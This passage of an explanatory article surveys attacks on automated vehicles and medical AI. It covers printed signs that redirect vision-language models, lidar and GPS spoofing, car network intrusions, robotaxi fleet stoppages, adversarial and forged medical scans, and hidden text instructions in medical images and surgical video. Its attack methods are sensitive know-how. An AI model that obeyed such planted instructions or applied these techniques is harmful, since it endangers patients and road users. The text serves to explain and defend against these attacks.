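InternVL drove poorly even without a sign, so the sign accounts for only 18 of its 51 percentage points. GPT-4o was much more reliable than InternVL without a sign but much easier to redirect with one, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading. If they are right, improving a model's ability to read could make it more vulnerable to this attack, unless its developers also teach it which text to ignore.

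Two experiments went beyond still images. In a flight simulator, a drone always landed on a clear roof rather than one strewn with debris. When the researchers added a sign calling the debris-strewn roof safe, the drone went there in 92% of runs. They also blocked a small robot car's path in a university corridor with a second robot. GPT-4o ordered the car forward in 4% of tests without a sign, 88% with a printed sign on the obstacle, and 93% with the sign to one side. In one case, the model's explanation mentioned the risk of a collision, then cited the sign as a reason to think moving forward was safe.

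These experiments differ considerably from an attack on a car on sale. Both were off-the-shelf models with no special training for driving, and GPT-4o is old by the standards of late 2026. The driving figure counts answers to questions about photographs, and no full-size car moved. The attacker could also test phrases on the target model and knew its operator's standing instructions. The study shows what can go wrong if such a model chooses a vehicle's actions, but it does not measure how often a production system would make the same mistake.

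A car has to read road signs, and at roadworks it may have to follow a board held up by an unfamiliar worker, so telling the model to ignore all writing would not solve the problem. The researchers also got their signs to work in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, so passers-by might not understand the instructions.

### False light for lidar

A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. Light travels there and back, so the distance is

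speed of light × time ÷ 2

A lidar pulse reflected from a car 30 metres ahead returns after 200 billionths of a second. If a pulse from an attacker's laser reaches the sensor after 100 billionths, the sensor records a point 15 metres away. Enough of these false points can look like an obstacle, and the car may brake for it. An attacker can also hide a real car or pedestrian from the scan by firing rapid pulses at the sensor to drown out the true reflections.

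The hard part of spoofing a car's lidar from the roadside is hitting the small sensor with a laser while the car is moving, and earlier demonstrations had worked only at about walking pace. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) presents equipment, designed for realistic road speeds and distances, that detects the lidar on an approaching car, tracks it and keeps the laser pointed at it. The paper's method for hiding objects from the lidar can also work against recent sensors that give their pulses a "fingerprint", a pattern that helps the sensor tell its own reflections from other light.

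The researchers tried the removal attack on a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, at night on a closed private road. They kept to 5 km/h to avoid damaging the site. The test covers the path from the laser to the driving software, but a car at that speed has far more time to recover than one in traffic.

Removing an object from the scan does not guarantee a crash either. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, breaks each attack into a chain of errors and lists the conditions for each error. For object removal to cause a collision, the lidar has to outweigh the car's other sensors when the software combines their readings, the attacker has to keep up the interference almost continuously, and the hidden object has to be close. Combining sensors can therefore prevent the collision, provided the software doesn't let the lidar override the other sensors.

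A car can also go wrong by miscalculating its own position. Many self-driving systems find their position by sliding the latest lidar scan over a stored map until the two line up. False points in the scan can make a wrong position look like the best match. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes how to find where along a route this matching is easiest to disturb. In experiments with real vehicles, its attack produced errors of more than 4.2 metres in all three popular positioning programs tested. A typical traffic lane is narrower than that, so a car could drive off the road or towards oncoming traffic while its calculated position was still in its lane.

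Older attacks often failed near walls, poles and parked cars, which give the software more true points to match. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, March 2026) reported much better success in city streets and indoors by changing the false points over time so that they fit together from one scan to the next. The same team found that a car can detect the attack by comparing its lidar position with readings from its inertial sensors, which measure its movement without taking in light or radio signals.

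A sensor shielded from stray laser light could still be attacked with electromagnetic interference. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) reports that this interference can disturb the receiving circuit, the internal monitoring sensors and the parts that steer the beam, even in units built to pass strict interference tests.

### False satellites

Lasers aimed at lidar remain a research subject, but interference with satellite navigation disrupts real journeys every day. Most of it comes from armed forces, though criminals use it too. GPS and similar systems calculate position by timing radio signals from several satellites. An error of one millionth of a second in a signal's arrival time changes the measured distance to that satellite by 300 metres. Jamming overwhelms the signals with noise, so the receiver cannot work out its position. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeits, so the receiver calculates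 a wrong position while appearing to work normally.

Neither requires much power. Hunt (2026) explains in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* that the signals are easy to overpower because they travel more than 20,000 kilometres and are very faint on arrival.

The ships and aircraft in the following cases were not steered by learned models, but the cases are relevant to cars and drones that are, because a driving program that receives a false position has the same problem as a captain who does. For automated vehicles too, jamming is less harmful than spoofing, because software can easily notice a lost signal but gets no such warning from a plausible false position.

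Military GPS interference is usually aimed at drones and missiles, but it also disrupts civilian traffic. On 28 February 2026, at the start of the war between Iran and the US and Israel, the navigation systems of more than 1,100 commercial ships malfunctioned, and some placed their ships at airports or at a nuclear power plant (Hunt, 2026, *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*). The figure comes from the shipping intelligence company Windward, which counted more than 1,650 affected vessels on 7 March (Shukla, 2026, *GPS Jamming Explained*). Estimates differ by source, and Lloyd's List Intelligence, another maritime data firm, logged only 655 affected vessels between the start of the war and 3 March.

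One ship's false position also misleads other crews, because ships broadcast their GPS positions so that others can avoid them. Kassas, in *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals*, describes "ghost ships" that look real to nearby vessels, and notes that public reports have linked groundings and collisions in 2024 and 2025 to interference. Vehicles that shared their positions with one another could spread errors in the same way.

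In aircraft, a false position can set off the terrain alarm, so the crew hears an order to pull up while flying at a safe height. False signals can also make the map display jump by miles and disrupt the clocks and weather radar. Benoit Figuet, who tracks such incidents, told Hunt that interference affects about 900 flights a day. Ron Hay, president of an international federation of pilots' associations, fears that pilots who regularly hear false warnings will stop trusting true ones. Some pilots already switch the terrain alarm off, so they would get no warning if they really were too low.

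Longer-run totals of GPS interference are hard to compare because one event can affect many flights and crews may not report every event. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that the UN's civil aviation agency recorded 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024, about 1,700 a month, while a separate working group estimated 41,000 spoofed flights in a single month.

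Interference can also coincide with an accident without causing it. On 14 May 2026 a medical plane hit a mountainside near Ruidoso, New Mexico, before dawn, killing all four people on board. The US military was jamming GPS in the area, and the Federal Aviation Administration had warned pilots to expect it. WTOP News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026) summarises the investigators' preliminary report. When the crew reported GPS trouble, the air traffic controller guided them towards a landing system on the ground and got the military to stop jamming. The pilots then said they could see the airport and would land by eye, so the controller let the jamming resume. Shortly afterwards the plane struck the mountain at 9,950 feet.

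*Military GPS Jamming Under Scrutiny In Fatal New Mexico Medevac Accident* (Walsh, 2026) reports that investigators are examining whether the jamming exercise contributed to the crash and expect to identify the cause in 2027. John Cox, a retired airline pilot who now runs a safety consultancy, said that losing GPS should not mean losing the aircraft, and that other factors must have contributed. Steve Arroyo, another former airline pilot, pointed out that GPS allows precise approaches through mountains, with margins that older equipment cannot match. Both can be right, since a crew can have an adequate substitute for GPS and still be in more danger while using it.

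## Vehicle networks, remote support and shared software

An altered sign or a roadside laser can affect only the vehicles that pass it. Robotaxis also depend on computers and people far away, usually the same ones for the whole fleet. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) explains that operators run their fleets from central cloud servers, with shared systems for routing, navigation and remote assistance. Someone who broke into those servers, or just disabled them, could affect hundreds of cars without going near one.

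| Shared dependency | What it does | What an outage could do | What an intruder could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud servers | Assign rides and routes, monitor the cars | Leave cars without instructions, or make them stop | Misdirect cars, or stop many at once |
| Customer apps | Book rides, or unlock and locate a private car | Lock customers out | Track people, or unlock their cars |
| Over-the-air updates | Replace a car's software through its mobile connection | Delay repairs | Install altered software on many cars |
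| Maps | Record lanes, signs and stop lines | Leave cars with an old road layout | Move or delete a lane |
| Remote helpers | Advise or steer a car in difficulty | Leave the car stuck | Give the car false advice |
| Common chips | Run the software or the radio link | Disable every model that uses a faulty chip | Use one flaw against several makes |

Remote helpers work in two ways. In remote assistance, a person answers a question or suggests a path, and the car still does its own steering and braking. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes over the connection. If the video reaches a remote driver a fifth of a second late, a car going 30 mph has already moved nearly three metres. Remote driving also gives an intruder more direct power, because whoever controls the driver's console can steer the car. Stanford CIS, a research centre at the university's law school, distinguishes remote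 assistance from remote driving and notes that Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, uses remote drivers at a support centre in Wuhan.

### From the entertainment system to the brakes

A modern car contains many small computers, which exchange messages over an internal network called the CAN bus. A message might report the speed of a wheel or request more power from the engine. The network's original design has no way to check which computer sent a message, so an intruder who reaches the network can imitate other parts of the car.

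In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely took control of a Jeep Cherokee's steering and brakes through its entertainment system, Uconnect, as Centrum.cz's *Moderní auta mají nebezpečné slabiny. Hackeři mohou ovládnout vaše brzdy* recounts. Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States to install corrected software, according to Sözcü's *Sürücülerin her gün farkında olmadan kullandığı özellik*. The attack bypassed the person driving the Jeep. The same kind of attack on a driverless car would bypass its driving model, so reading signs accurately would not prevent it.

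Ten years later, researchers at the security company Kaspersky gained access to a manufacturer's entire fleet of connected cars through one of its contractors. They started with a flaw in the contractor's public web application and worked through poorly protected accounts to the servers that manage the cars' data connections. From there they could load altered software onto the unit that links a car to the internet, and through it reach the engine and transmission. An attacker could have forced a gear change or switched off the engine while the car was moving, according to IT-Online's *Grand theft telematics* (2025). Owners could have done nothing about the underlying mistakes, such as weak passwords and unencrypted data, which Kaspersky's Artem Zinenko said were common in the industry.

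### 413 reported vulnerabilities

A study from the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden suggests that security researchers now find many of a car's weaknesses outside the car. Srijita Basu, Miroslaw Staron and three colleagues published it in *Software Quality Journal* on 12 September 2026, according to Market Business News' *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*. They searched the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws, for connected-vehicle entries from January 2022 to September 2024, and checked them against other security sources. They sorted the 413 flaws by affected software, severity and the stage of development at which each arose, then compared the results with research covering 2010 to 2019.

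External applications (phone apps, websites and cloud services) accounted for 36.2% of the flaws, and in-vehicle software for 23.5%. New Atlas' *Your car’s smartest features are opening doors for hackers* reports that the external share had nearly tripled, which implies an earlier share of about one in eight. Many were familiar web flaws, and the researchers also found factory passwords that owners had never changed.

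The flaws' severity ratings had also risen. About 45% were rated high and another 16% critical, whereas an earlier study had rated only 5% critical. These ratings describe what an intruder could do to a computer and its data, so a critical flaw in a customer database might expose a million addresses without affecting how any vehicle drives. Leaked data can still put people in danger. In December 2024, researchers revealed that location records for about 800,000 Volkswagen Group vehicles had been accessible online, and a stalker could have used them to follow a driver's movements.

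Neither change measures how likely an attack is. The external share can rise because manufacturers release more apps, because more researchers examine them, or because people report fewer flaws inside cars. The total also depends on how researchers select the entries. Basu and Staron (2025) collected 1,663 entries for 2018 to September 2024 in *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities*, a much higher yearly rate. According to Sözcü, only 17 automotive flaws from the newer study's period appeared in the US cybersecurity agency's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. That list omits attacks nobody noticed, but the small number is a good reason not to treat each of the 413 entries as a way to crash a car.

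The study's findings about shared code are more directly relevant to fleets. Developers save time by building on libraries, ready-made software that anyone can reuse. The team ran five scanning tools on 20 open-source projects related to cars and found 827 vulnerable libraries, some of them used by more than one project. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes similar scans of driving systems. One found 15 critical vulnerabilities in Apollo, Baidu's open-source system, and another found three vulnerabilities, none critical, in openpilot, a driver-assistance program. A scanner flags a library whether or not an attacker could reach the faulty part, and Baidu's taxis may run different versions of the software.

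Rival manufacturers also install the same chips, as Chip.pl points out, so a fault in one chip's built-in software can affect several brands. Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2025), in *An AUTOSAR-Aligned Architectural Study of Vulnerabilities in Automotive SoC Software*, examined 180 vulnerabilities in the software of such chips and found that some went unfixed for a long time.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

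At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, the traffic police in Wuhan began to receive calls about Apollo Go taxis that had stopped in the road. *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026) describes videos of cars standing on main roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing while other drivers steered around them. A traffic officer said at least 100 had stopped, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* (Singh) puts the city's fleet at more than 1,000 cars, but *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (星岛头条, 2026) puts it at about 400, so the stopped cars may have been a tenth of the fleet or a quarter of it.

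The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that passengers could open the doors, but some cars had stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓* describes a man whose car stopped on an elevated road among speeding lorries. The SOS button got him no help, and his calls from the screen in the back kept cutting off. At about 10 p.m. the car drove itself to the edge of the road, but he stayed inside because he did not know where he could safely walk. Police and an Apollo Go driver reached him about an hour later. The car's move to the roadside suggests that its sensors and steering were working by then.

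One passenger reached customer service through the SOS button in about ten seconds, was told there was a network fault, and got out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another had to call the helpline more than 20 times before anyone answered.

Several drivers ran into the stopped taxis. Futurism's *Reality Brake Check*, citing Wired, counts at least three crashes. In one, the car ahead swerved around a stationary taxi, leaving the driver behind it too little time to brake. *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan*, a report by the Spanish news agency EFE on Swissinfo, says there were no accidents, but dashcam footage shows a collision. The police reported no injuries.

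The police gave "system failure" as the preliminary cause. In July, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reported that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud, and that this had triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping where they were, even in a traffic lane, instead of pulling over. Baidu has not confirmed this explanation, and by early September it had not published the cause or said what it had changed.

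No one has reported evidence of an attack. Cybersecitalia's *Il "blackout" dei robo-taxi a Wuhan* (2026) lists a faulty update, corrupted maps and deliberate radio interference as possible causes, but this is conjecture. If the lost connection was the cause, an attacker could have produced the same result by blocking the connection. A car cannot easily tell whether a signal is missing because of a broken server, a flood of junk traffic or a jammed mobile network. The attacker would not have to deceive a sensor or forge a command, so passwords and encryption on the cars' commands would not help.

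Baidu suspended the service across Wuhan the next day. Chinese regulators also stopped issuing new permits, which kept every robotaxi company from adding cars or entering new cities, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Regulators gradually resumed issuing permits after an industry-wide review ended in late June, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). A draft national standard would require cars to cope with a lost connection on their own. By 3 August, customers could again book rides in three Wuhan districts, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). The busy centre remained closed to the taxis, and some customers in one outlying district waited a long time without getting a car.

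### San Francisco's dark traffic lights

Three months before the Wuhan stoppage, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and many of Waymo's taxis stopped in and near the dark junctions. Traffic there was slow, so they were less dangerous than the taxis on Wuhan's highways. Gizmodo's *Getting stuck inside a glitching robotaxi is a whole new thing* (2026) attributes the stops to a system through which the cars request feedback. An industry insider quoted by HK01 described the event as a minimal risk stop. Both accounts can be true, since a car that gets no answer needs a default action, which is usually to stop.

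A remote support system can fail even if every helper and computer works normally. Suppose 20 helpers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary evening the fleet sends 10 requests a minute, and each gets an immediate answer. If a power cut raises this to 100 a minute, the queue grows by 60 requests a minute, and after ten minutes a car joining it has to wait another 15. These figures are illustrative, but any fleet that shares a few helpers among many cars relies on the cars needing help at different times.

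An attacker could therefore stop cars by disrupting something the operator does not own. In San Francisco, the original fault was in the city's electricity supply, whereas the reported fault in Wuhan was in the link to Baidu's own servers.

### One stopped car a day

Engineers use the term common-cause failure for many units failing together because they share a part, a program or a supplier. Take two fleets of 1,000 cars. In the first, each car breaks down on one day in 1,000, independently of the others. In the second, the cars never break down on their own, but a shared fault stops all 1,000 of them on one day in 1,000. Both fleets average one stopped car a day:

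1,000 cars × 1/1,000 = 1

1,000 cars at once × 1/1,000 = 1

| | Independent faults | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average stopped cars a day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no stopped car | 37% | 99.9% |
| Ten or more cars stopped on the same day | Once in about 25,000 years | Once in about 2.7 years |
| Stopped cars on the worst day of a typical decade | 6 | 1,000 |

Only the second fleet can block a city, yet it looks safer for most of its life. A regulator who watched it for a year would have a 69% chance of seeing no breakdown.

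The stopped cars also have to share the same recovery crews. If an operator has ten crews and each can free two cars an hour, the first fleet's usual breakdown is over within half an hour. Clearing 100 cars, about as many as stopped in Wuhan, would take five hours, and clearing all 1,000 cars of the second fleet would take 50. 김 (2026), in *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태*, reports Chinese commentators' argument that a safe stop can be the right response for one car and still endanger a city's traffic when dozens of cars stop together.

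Real fleets have both kinds of fault, and making each car more reliable reduces only the faults that stop cars one at a time. If a fleet had both faults in the example, making each car ten times as reliable would cut the average from two stopped cars a day to 1.1, but the whole fleet would still stop as often as before. An attacker who found a shared fault could also wait to use it until the evening rush hour or an evacuation.

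### One repair for every car

Shared software also makes repair much easier. An operator that finds a fault in one robotaxi can correct it in all of them with one update, whereas a human taxi driver who learns to avoid a dangerous manoeuvre improves only their own driving. Sending a large update over the air costs about $66.50 a vehicle, compared with $500 for a conventional recall, according to a Harman Automotive estimate quoted by Perforce, which sells software-testing tools. At those prices, a recall the size of the Jeep's would cost about $93 million instead of $700 million. Harman has an interest in the comparison because it sells update software, and some faults still need a mechanic. For safety, speed matters more than cost, because an unrepaired car remains open to an attack that may already be public.

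Help Net Security's *Connected cars are racing ahead, but security is stuck in neutral* (2025) warns that compromised software could reach large numbers of vehicles through an update. A car can reject software that lacks the manufacturer's digital signature, a code that shows who issued the file and that nobody has changed it since. But a signature doesn't protect against the manufacturer's mistakes or an intruder who can use its signing system.

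An operator also has to know how to fix a fault before it can send out the fix. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways after its cars had driven into construction zones, calling the problem "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order applied only in California, but Waymo paused freeway rides in every market (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*).

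## Altered scans and body-sensor readings

Hospital scans also pass through several computers before anyone acts on them. A chest CT scan combines many X-ray images into a three-dimensional picture. A workstation beside the scanner sends the images to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores them for staff to view and analyse. In some hospitals, a model then marks suspicious spots or moves urgent cases up the queue. A radiologist examines the images and writes a report, which another doctor uses to choose a treatment.

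| Stage | What someone could change there |
|---|---|
| Scanner or camera | The picture itself, for example with a sticker on a camera's lens |
| Network link to the PACS | Every scan the machine sends, if the link is unencrypted |
| PACS | Any stored scan |
| Model | The copy of the scan that the model receives, perhaps on its way to an outside company |
| Radiologist's workstation | The scans that this radiologist views |
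| Report | The radiologist's written findings |
| Treatment | The order for a drug or an operation |

A change near the top of the table misleads everyone further down. If an attacker alters only the model's copy of the scan, the radiologist still has the original and can overrule the model, although people sometimes defer to wrong advice.

### Thirty seconds in a radiology department

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tested the network link at a working hospital, with its permission. They waited one night until cleaners opened the doors, then hid a small computer between a CT scanner's workstation and the PACS. Installing it took 30 seconds, and they could control it from a waiting room about 20 metres away. When they scanned a medical dummy, they could intercept and alter its images because the network carried them unencrypted. Within ten minutes, the device had also picked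 up the passwords of more than 27 staff. The PACS supplier, which had over 2,000 installations worldwide, told the team that encrypting this internal traffic was not common practice.

Intruders may not need to enter the building if they can reach the PACS over the internet. In 2019, Mirsky's team used a public search tool to find 842 exposed PACS servers. Help Net Security's *Medical devices patients rely on most are least prepared for quantum attacks* reports that the security company Forescout counted more than 5,500 medical information systems exposed online in 2026. Roughly 2,500 (46%) were patient-record platforms and 2,200 (40%) were PACS.

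Forescout sells security products to hospitals, so it benefits from reporting a large number of exposed systems. An exposed system is one that outsiders can reach, and the count does not show how many of these systems would let a stranger log in or alter a scan. The two PACS figures also do not measure growth, because the searches may have used different methods.

### Choosing a small change

An intruder who reaches a scan can make a change too faint for a person to notice, in order to mislead a model. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, give the standard formula for choosing it:

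altered image = the x′ that maximises loss(model(x′), y), with |x′ − x| ≤ ε at every pixel

Here x is the original image, y is the correct diagnosis and ε is the most that any pixel may change. The loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, while the attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise it.

Suppose a simple model scores an image of a mole by multiplying the brightness of each of its 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the results. It calls the mole malignant if the total is above zero. A harmless mole scores −1. An attacker then brightens every pixel with a positive weight and darkens every pixel with a negative weight, each by 0.02. Each change adds only 0.0002 to the score, but the 10,000 changes together add 2, so the mole now scores +1 and the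 model calls it malignant.

Random changes of the same size as an attack's would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.02, so ordinary camera noise is very unlikely to have the same effect.

Real image models are more complicated than a weighted sum, so the best direction to change each pixel shifts as the image changes. The usual attack takes many small steps, recalculating the directions after each one and bringing any pixel that has passed the limit back within it.

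In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues tried this on three models they had built to resemble the best published ones. The models detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and melanoma in photographs of skin. The table gives each model's accuracy.

| | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
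| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Faint change, designed on the model itself | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Faint change, designed on a similar model | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Visible patch, designed on a similar model | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Visible patch cut from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The researchers trained the "similar model" separately from the target but gave it the same design. Real attackers might not know the target's design, but Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that most successful medical image models were based on a small set of standard designs.

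Standardised images also make scans easier to attack than road signs, where a sticker has to work from many distances and angles. Technicians take X-rays with a set position and exposure, and someone who edits the digital file knows exactly which pixels the model will receive. The doubts that Lu and colleagues raised about altered road signs therefore apply much less to scans.

Ma and colleagues found that medical images needed even smaller changes than everyday photographs to fool a model. They attributed this mainly to networks larger than the task required and partly to the complex textures of living tissue. They also found that the attacks were easy to detect. Given one altered and one clean image, a simple detector would rate the altered one as more suspicious over 98% of the time, apparently because the changes spread well beyond the diseased area.

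Attack methods have since adapted. In *LatAtk*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe one that changes only the diseased area of an image, tries to preserve its texture, and aims to work on unfamiliar models. This would leave less evidence for a detector that relies on changes elsewhere in the image. They report that the attack outperformed earlier methods on skin and retina images.

Even an excellent detector raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose it catches 98% of altered scans and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. If a hospital takes 100,000 scans a year and an attacker alters one, staff would have to investigate about 2,000 false alarms to find it.

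### Tumours added and removed

A faint change to a scan does not affect what a radiologist sees in it. Mirsky's team also showed how an attacker could mislead the radiologist, by adding fake lung cancers to CT scans and removing real ones. They used a generative adversarial network, a pair of models trained against each other, in which one produces images and the other tries to tell them from real ones. Their program cut a small cube out of a scan, filled in its centre to match the surrounding tissue, and pasted it back.

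Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years' experience, then examined 80 scans without knowing that any had been altered. The team had added cancer to 30 and removed it from another 30. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of their 90 readings of scans with an added tumour, and found none in 81 of their 90 readings of scans with the tumour removed. A screening model that had won a major competition misdiagnosed 56 of the 60 altered scans according to the paper's detailed results, although the introduction gives a failure rate of 100%.

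After the team explained the attack, the radiologists examined 20 more scans. They still misdiagnosed 60% of those with added cancers and 87% of those with cancers removed, and also suspected some genuine scans. These percentages are rough because there were only five scans of each kind.

Simpler forgeries were much less convincing. When the team had a program paste real tumours into ten healthy scans, one of the radiologists identified all ten as fake. The pasted tumours cut across airways and did not match the grain of the surrounding image.

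The radiologists judged that a third of the cancers added to scans needed an immediate biopsy or operation. A biopsy would probably reveal the error, but only after the patient had undergone it. Removing a cancer from a scan is more dangerous because doctors who see a clean scan have less reason to order another test. The attacker would have to alter any later scan too, or the tumour would show up.

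Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, used similar methods on mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. They had 4,346 images from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had cancer confirmed by biopsy. They trained a diagnostic model on 80% of the data and tested it on images it had not seen, of which it classified 363 correctly. The team then added signs of cancer to the healthy images and removed them from the images that showed cancer. The model's answer changed as intended on 251 of the 363, or 69.1%. Removing signs of cancer worked on 42 of 44 images, and adding them worked on 209 of 319.

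Unlike an attack with faint noise, a convincing forged tumour can mislead a model that reads the image correctly, so a more accurate model might be easier to mislead. The tested model distinguished forged cancers from forged healthy tissue better than it distinguished real cancers from real healthy tissue. Better diagnosis does not solve this problem, so hospitals also need a way to check that a scan is the one the scanner took.

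Zhou and colleagues also asked five breast-imaging specialists to sort 436 images, half of them altered, into real and fake. The specialists then studied 100 pairs of real and altered images and sorted a new set of 440.

| Experience in breast imaging | Altered images spotted | Real images recognised | Altered images spotted after training | Real images recognised after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
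| 14 years | 29% | 94% | 30% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 100% | 51% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 94% | 70% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 61% | 27% | 65% |

The headline range of 29% to 71% can mislead, because a reader who called every image fake would spot all the altered ones. The least experienced specialist spotted 44% of the altered images but also failed to recognise 39% of the real ones, which is little better than guessing. Only the specialist with seven years' experience did well on both altered and real images. Training clearly helped one reader, while another got better at spotting altered images but worse, by about as much, at recognising real ones.

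The specialists were looking for forgeries, which radiologists don't normally do, but they lacked the earlier scans and medical histories that might reveal a forgery. The images also had lower resolution than the originals. The team tested only one diagnostic model, and it had missed 30 of the 74 real cancers in the test set.

### Instructions hidden in an image

A line of text can also mislead vision-language models, as the experiments with printed road signs showed. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025), Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues gave four of these models 18 medical images, each showing a confirmed cancer, and asked for a description. They added an instruction to describe the organ as healthy, either in the typed request, in the image itself, or in the preceding image. Some of the lettering was tiny or nearly the same shade as its background, so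 a person could easily miss it.

| Model | Cancers missed without the instruction | Cancers missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The attacker does not need to access the model's weights or calculate pixel changes. Anyone who handles the image before the model receives it could add the text, including an outside clinic that sends scans on a disc. Telling the model to answer ethically cut the attack's success against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but neither this instruction nor a second copy of the model used to look for malicious content reliably protected the other models.

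Zhang, Qadir and colleagues extended the test to video in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (2026). They gave four models 100 clips and eight tasks, such as detecting bleeding or a piece of gauze in the patient. False text displayed throughout a clip cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 80% to 50% and GPT-o4-mini-high's from 65% to 24%. Text shown only briefly reduced accuracy less.

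The attack could cause both missed bleeding and false alarms. A caption denying any bleeding cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's detection of real bleeding from 100% to 77%. A caption reporting bleeding that was not there cut the openly available Qwen 2.5-VL from 70% correct to 3%. In one test on GPT-o4-mini-high, a label designed to look like ordinary device information worked as well as an obvious caption.

Burbano and colleagues suggested that models that are better at reading text are easier to redirect with a sign. The surgical results are a partial counterexample, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than the earlier Gemini 1.5 Pro but lost less accuracy under attack. Its answers occasionally included a warning that the text in the video did not match the scene. Both studies tested only general-purpose models, all older than the best of late 2026, and neither tested a product in use at a hospital.

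### Altering the report instead

An objection to all these attacks is that anyone able to alter a scan could more easily alter the report. This is largely true of an intruder who has free access to a hospital's network and wants to harm one patient, since deleting a sentence about a tumour requires no machine learning. Mirsky and colleagues noted that the system which manages radiologists' reports can also provide a route into the PACS, so an intruder may well be able to reach both reports and scans.

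If an attacker falsifies only the report, it conflicts with the scan, and someone may notice. The radiologist may remember the case, a surgeon may open the images before operating, and the next radiologist will probably compare old scans with new ones. Altering the scan before anyone reads it takes more work but is harder to discover, because the radiologist then writes a false report in good faith, and a second opinion based on the same images is likely to agree with it.

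The objection fails when the attacker controls the image but not the decision, as when a clinic sends photographs to an insurer's model. A cheat might still find it easier to send a picture of a different patient. Finlayson's *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019) replies that doctors and companies would hesitate to send an overtly fraudulent image, for legal and moral reasons, but might be comfortable rotating a real one or picking the most favourable of several. Insurers can also check whose image it is, since retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, and a faint change would leave those features intact.

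### Billing as a motive

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* that insiders have a financial motive to manipulate medical models. American doctors often earn a fee for each procedure, and insurers use software, including learned models, to decide which claims to pay. Some doctors already "upcode", billing for a more expensive service than the one they provided.

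Other adjustments are harder to condemn. The Endocrine Society, a professional body, advised doctors on its website not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject that combination. It recommended billing instead for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Every code on such a claim is true, but the doctor has chosen the codes to get a particular result from a program, much as a spammer chooses harmless words.

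Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues expected the same contest to spread to images. Suppose an insurer pays for removing a mole only if a model calls it suspicious. A dishonest clinic might first submit images of other patients' moles, then make faint changes to the images once the insurer started checking identities. If it chose borderline moles, on which experts disagree, an auditor would struggle to prove fraud. A drug company could alter the scans taken after treatment to make a trial look successful. Insurers could also alter images to avoid paying for an operation.

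Some people might manipulate a model for a patient's benefit. In the paper's hypothetical example, a patient badly needs an opioid painkiller, but an insurer's risk model would block the prescription. The doctor could add phrases to the patient's record that lower the risk score.

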